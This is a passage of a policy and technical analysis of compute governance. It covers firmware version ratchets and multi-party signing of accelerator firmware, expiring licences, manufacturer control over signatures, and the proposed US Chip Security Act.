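The 2,000 GPUs might already be in 250 complete servers, each with working NVLink connections. A DGX H100 owner has to update all eight GPUs on a board together, so a missed update would usually affect a whole server. NVIDIA says updating one of these boards takes about 12 minutes. If a downgrade took as long, the owner could downgrade all 250 boards one after another in about 50 hours, without opening any chips.

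The danger falls quickly as the unprotected share of the fleet shrinks. If only 0.1% of the fleet had missed the increase, the owner would have 100 unprotected GPUs, and the same training would take more than three years. Finding the last few hundred unprotected servers may therefore help more than any improvement to the 98% that already enforce the rule.

If inspectors checked the minimum on one GPU in each of 100 randomly chosen servers, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 250 unprotected servers. To find all of them, they would have to check all 12,500 servers, most practically through signed reports that include the ratchet value.

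At least the inspectors would need to repeat that check only when a new flaw required a higher minimum. An owner can change the installed firmware as soon as an inspector leaves, but cannot lower a minimum set in fuses. Once a GPU reports a minimum of 3, it will permanently reject releases 1 and 2, provided that the report is genuine and the version check works. A GPU that had missed an earlier increase could catch up at the next one by burning several fuses at once.

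Until an accelerator's minimum firmware version has been confirmed, a Verifier should assume that it can run firmware that accepts unencrypted links. In this example, all 2,000 GPUs would then count as unmonitored, which is 1,500 more than an agreement with a limit of 500 could tolerate, even if every one was running the latest firmware on the day of the inspection.

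## Who controls the signature on the firmware

Signature checks and minimum versions stop an owner from changing an accelerator's firmware, but they do not restrain whoever signs it. The manufacturer could remove the encrypted-only rule by writing a release without it, giving that release a high enough version number and signing it. Accelerators would accept the release like any other update and would no longer need the guard, so governments could lose control even if they had audited every line of the guard's code.

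### The manufacturer and its government

NVIDIA signs the firmware for its GPUs and, as a US company, must obey US law. How far a government can compel a company to sign software is unsettled. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign iPhone software that would make it easier to guess the passcode of a dead attacker's phone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on it.

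A manufacturer might resist less if its government wanted an exemption for the government's own data centres. NVIDIA could tie a special firmware release to the serial numbers of those GPUs, and few people would need to know about it. A foreign Verifier would need its own list of audited versions to detect the release through attestation, because NVIDIA could add the release to its published reference values.

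Whoever signs the firmware can also add restrictions, such as preventing the accelerator from working in a particular country. An owner who suspects this can currently decline the update.

### Closed and auditable firmware

A guard is easier to audit than an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is partly because the guard's designer could publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. They add that commercial chip makers rush to market and compromise on security testing, while their customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are.

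Publishing a design does not remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers, in which the NSA may have planted a subtle weakness. They suggest that rival states review a design together and demand a reason for each choice. They expect this to work better for firmware than for physical defences, because mathematical methods can sometimes prove that code is correct.

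Auditors also have to confirm that the chip runs the code they read. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre where British experts could examine the source code of its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it still could not be sure the examined code matched what was running in British networks. A reproducible build would solve this, because auditors could compile the source code themselves and check that the result matches, bit for bit, the file the manufacturer has signed. An accelerator manufacturer could allow this in a controlled room without publishing its code.

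An audit of the firmware covers only one release, and the manufacturer could sign a different one the next day. A government that depends on the encrypted-only rule therefore needs some say in which releases are signed.

### Approval by several parties

The flexHEG papers propose *k*-of-*n* approval for the guard's firmware. The guard stores the public keys of *n* named parties and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne set out the check as a short program that hashes the firmware, ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each party only once, and accepts the update once it finds *k* valid signatures. The program does not compare version numbers, so the guard would also need a ratchet to reject old releases that once had enough signatures.

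Suppose the five parties are the manufacturer, its home government, a rival government, a group of smaller states and an international inspectorate, and any three signatures are enough to approve an update. The manufacturer and its government have only two, so they need a third party's signature to remove a rule. But if the inspectorate signs with them, the rival government and the smaller states cannot stop the update.

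If an update needs signatures from three of five signers, blocking it takes three refusals, because two would leave three willing signers. In general, if an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed to approve | Refusals needed to block | Keys the parties can lose and still issue updates |
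|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With five parties, the number needed to approve a firmware update and the number needed to block one always add up to six. Requiring more approvals therefore makes the rule harder to remove but also makes a repair easier to block.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto, since a majority could otherwise write rules that slow down the chips or models one state relies on. Their basic design therefore requires every approver's signature but keeps the group small. A veto helps a government preserve an existing rule but is less useful for tightening one, because the approver most willing to accept risk can refuse to sign.

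Lost keys make updates easier to block. If one of the five parties loses its only key, any two of the remaining four can block an update. After a second loss, any one of the remaining three can. After a third, nobody can update the guard again, even to repair a flaw. A thief who steals one key needs only two more signatures to approve an update.

The parties can replace a lost key if at least three of them still have theirs, because an update can change the list of signers. But a guard in storage keeps its old list until someone installs that update, so the parties would have to keep a copy of the update for as long as old spares might return to use.

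### Extending shared approval to the accelerator

This arrangement applies only to the guard. To constrain the manufacturer, the accelerator would also have to require several signatures, starting with its root of trust.

NVIDIA could not fully add a multi-party check to existing GPUs. Their ROM accepts firmware signed by NVIDIA alone, so the company could later remove the check from replaceable firmware.

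Threshold cryptography might be a way around the fixed ROM. It splits a private key into shares, and any *k* holders can together produce one ordinary signature. Methods for doing this with RSA have existed for decades, and a chip that checks RSA signatures would not need any changes. However, NVIDIA already has the complete key and could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. For a new chip, the parties could create the shares together, so that nobody ever had the whole key.

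On boards with a CEC1736 controller, the controller could perhaps require another party's signature on the firmware before the GPU checks NVIDIA's. This would work only if a secure enclosure kept the owner from replacing or bypassing the controller.

Shared approval would also have to cover recovery images, debug tokens, the NVLink switches and any other firmware that can open a link. If NVIDIA kept sole control of any of these, it could bypass the rule.

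A designer could require fewer joint decisions by putting the code that refuses plaintext links in a small component that rarely changes, such as the FSP's firmware, and letting the manufacturer sign the rest alone. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest requiring more signatures for a whole-system update than for a change to a parameter file within a permitted range. A device can easily check that a number is within range, but it cannot determine whether a thousand changed lines of code are a harmless repair or a hidden way to open a plaintext link. The designer would therefore have to divide the firmware in advance, and a flaw in the manufacturer's part might still let an owner bypass the refusal.

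### The cost in delayed repairs

Each co-signer needs time to review a release. Suppose the manufacturer finishes an urgent repair, and the five parties take 3, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days to approve it. If any three approvals are enough, owners can install the repair after 14 days. If four are required, they wait 30 days, and if all five are required, they wait 60. Installing it across the world's data centres then takes more time.

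The reviewers would also learn about the flaw before anyone could fix it. In the 3-of-5 case, the fastest party would finish its review 11 days before the repair became available and could use that time to attack other owners' accelerators. A manufacturer has good reason not to send several governments the details of an unrepaired flaw in every chip it has sold.

An emergency procedure could let the manufacturer alone issue a repair that expires after two weeks unless the other parties approve it. But the manufacturer could use the same procedure to suspend the encrypted-only rule for two weeks, which is a quarter of the time DeepSeek took to train V3 and far longer than it takes to copy a model. The accelerator would have to reject a second emergency release straight after the first, or the manufacturer could keep renewing the suspension.

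It would be safer to let one party stop the accelerators in an emergency while requiring several to restart them. That would protect the rule, but it would also let that one party shut down every owner's machines.

### An owner who declines an update

Even if all five parties sign an update, the owner may not install it. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates enough when a guard only reports on past use, because its report identifies the rules it was following. Voluntary updates are not enough for a rule that the accelerator must enforce, because an owner who knows of a flaw in the current version can keep that version.

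If updates were voluntary, users would install only those that gave them more options, as Aarne and Petrie point out. An owner would decline the release that introduced the encrypted-only rule but readily accept one that removed it.

Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires and also states a minimum firmware version. Petrie's offline licensing design already stops the device when its licence runs out, and this version also stops it if its firmware is older than the licence allows. If version 2 has a flaw that version 3 repairs, the regulator then issues only licences that require at least version 3. An owner can keep using version 2 until the current licence expires, but must then update the firmware or the device will stop working.

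Shorter licences force repairs sooner but require more administration. With 90-day licences, an owner could exploit the flaw for up to three months. Six-day licences would reduce that to less than a week, but a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 17,000 licences a day instead of 1,100. The accelerators would not need an internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an isolated data centre could receive licences through data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, without leaking anything.

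If a licence counts clock cycles, an owner could leave some accelerators idle and save their allowance for later use with the flawed firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this. A licence that expires on a date avoids the problem but needs a clock that the owner cannot change.

A licensing scheme would still need the ratchet. The firmware reads the licence, so a release from before the scheme would ignore it, and the stored minimum would have to block every such release. An owner who found a flaw that disables the licence check could also avoid the update that repairs it.

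### Who could switch accelerators off

Compulsory updates give considerable power to whoever issues the licences. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar system in which each firmware release expires after, for example, three months. If the approvers have not agreed on the next one by then, every device locks down. A government that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

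Aarne and Petrie would avoid a general shutdown by letting some of the approvers extend the current release. If one signature were enough, no state could shut down another's accelerators, but a state could publicly approve a stricter release and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If an extension required four of five signatures, secret exemptions would be much harder, but two states could shut down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign.

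Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting releases. This could prevent secret extensions without requiring more signatures. They leave the details to future research. Attestation could also reveal accelerators still running the old release, except any that a state had reported lost.

They also mention a restrictive set of basic rules that would remain available after a release expired, so that owners could still run small or previously approved jobs and a shutdown would be less damaging. To preserve the encrypted-only rule, the basic set would have to keep the guard's authentication check. Otherwise, an owner could obtain plaintext links by letting the release expire.

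### What governments, owners and manufacturers want

Governments have reason to want enforcement in firmware because it stays with a chip after inspectors lose track of it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

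Under compulsory licences, an ordinary business that owns accelerators would depend on an outside authority's continued consent. A lost key or a political dispute could stop its machines. A foreign state would also worry that another country's government might influence the signer, and closed firmware makes that suspicion hard to disprove.

China raised this concern publicly on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks and supply supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by unnamed US experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The announcement included no technical evidence of a backdoor and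 did not require or forbid any kind of firmware.

NVIDIA responded on 5 August with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit such controls, and cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. He distinguished built-in controls from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

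By Reber's reasoning, NVIDIA would probably object to an encrypted-only rule that owners could not turn off, even though the rule needs no remote shutdown command. But the post only states company policy, so it does not legally prevent NVIDIA from signing such firmware or a government from requiring it. NVIDIA also used firmware to restrict its own customers in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining.

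NVIDIA may object less to tracking. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said in an interview that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could build the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He said NVIDIA had put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

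### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The original bill already included firmware among the possible mechanisms (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*).

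On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). On 18 November, Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was still negotiating the amendment's inclusion and that the final text was due in December.

The June version permits mechanisms in firmware but does not require them. The Commerce Department could instead choose on-site audits, or have a trusted company periodically confirm that it still has all its chips. Another option is for a chip to use secure software or firmware to answer signals from a server at a known location. This would help locate the chip but would not make it refuse work or reject plaintext links.

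The amendment also does not forbid firmware that restricts a chip. Under one clause, nothing in the amendment directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but the clause does not ban them. Another clause leaves the department's existing export-control powers intact. Under a third, the department need not mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware, so those checks are more likely to use software or firmware.

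A later stage could come closer to the encrypted-only rule. Within two years of the law's enactment, the department would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", and could then require those it considered appropriate. Firmware that refuses unencrypted links might qualify, although chip companies would probably argue that it hindered functionality. If Congress passed the law in December 2026 and the department took all the time allowed, such a requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030.

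The amendment gives foreign governments and independent auditors no role in signing firmware. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would create work for ten more government employees, who would write regulations, process export licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but it does not mention reviewing firmware. The June version also does not direct the department to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States, so an American developer could keep using accelerators there without any of these mechanisms.
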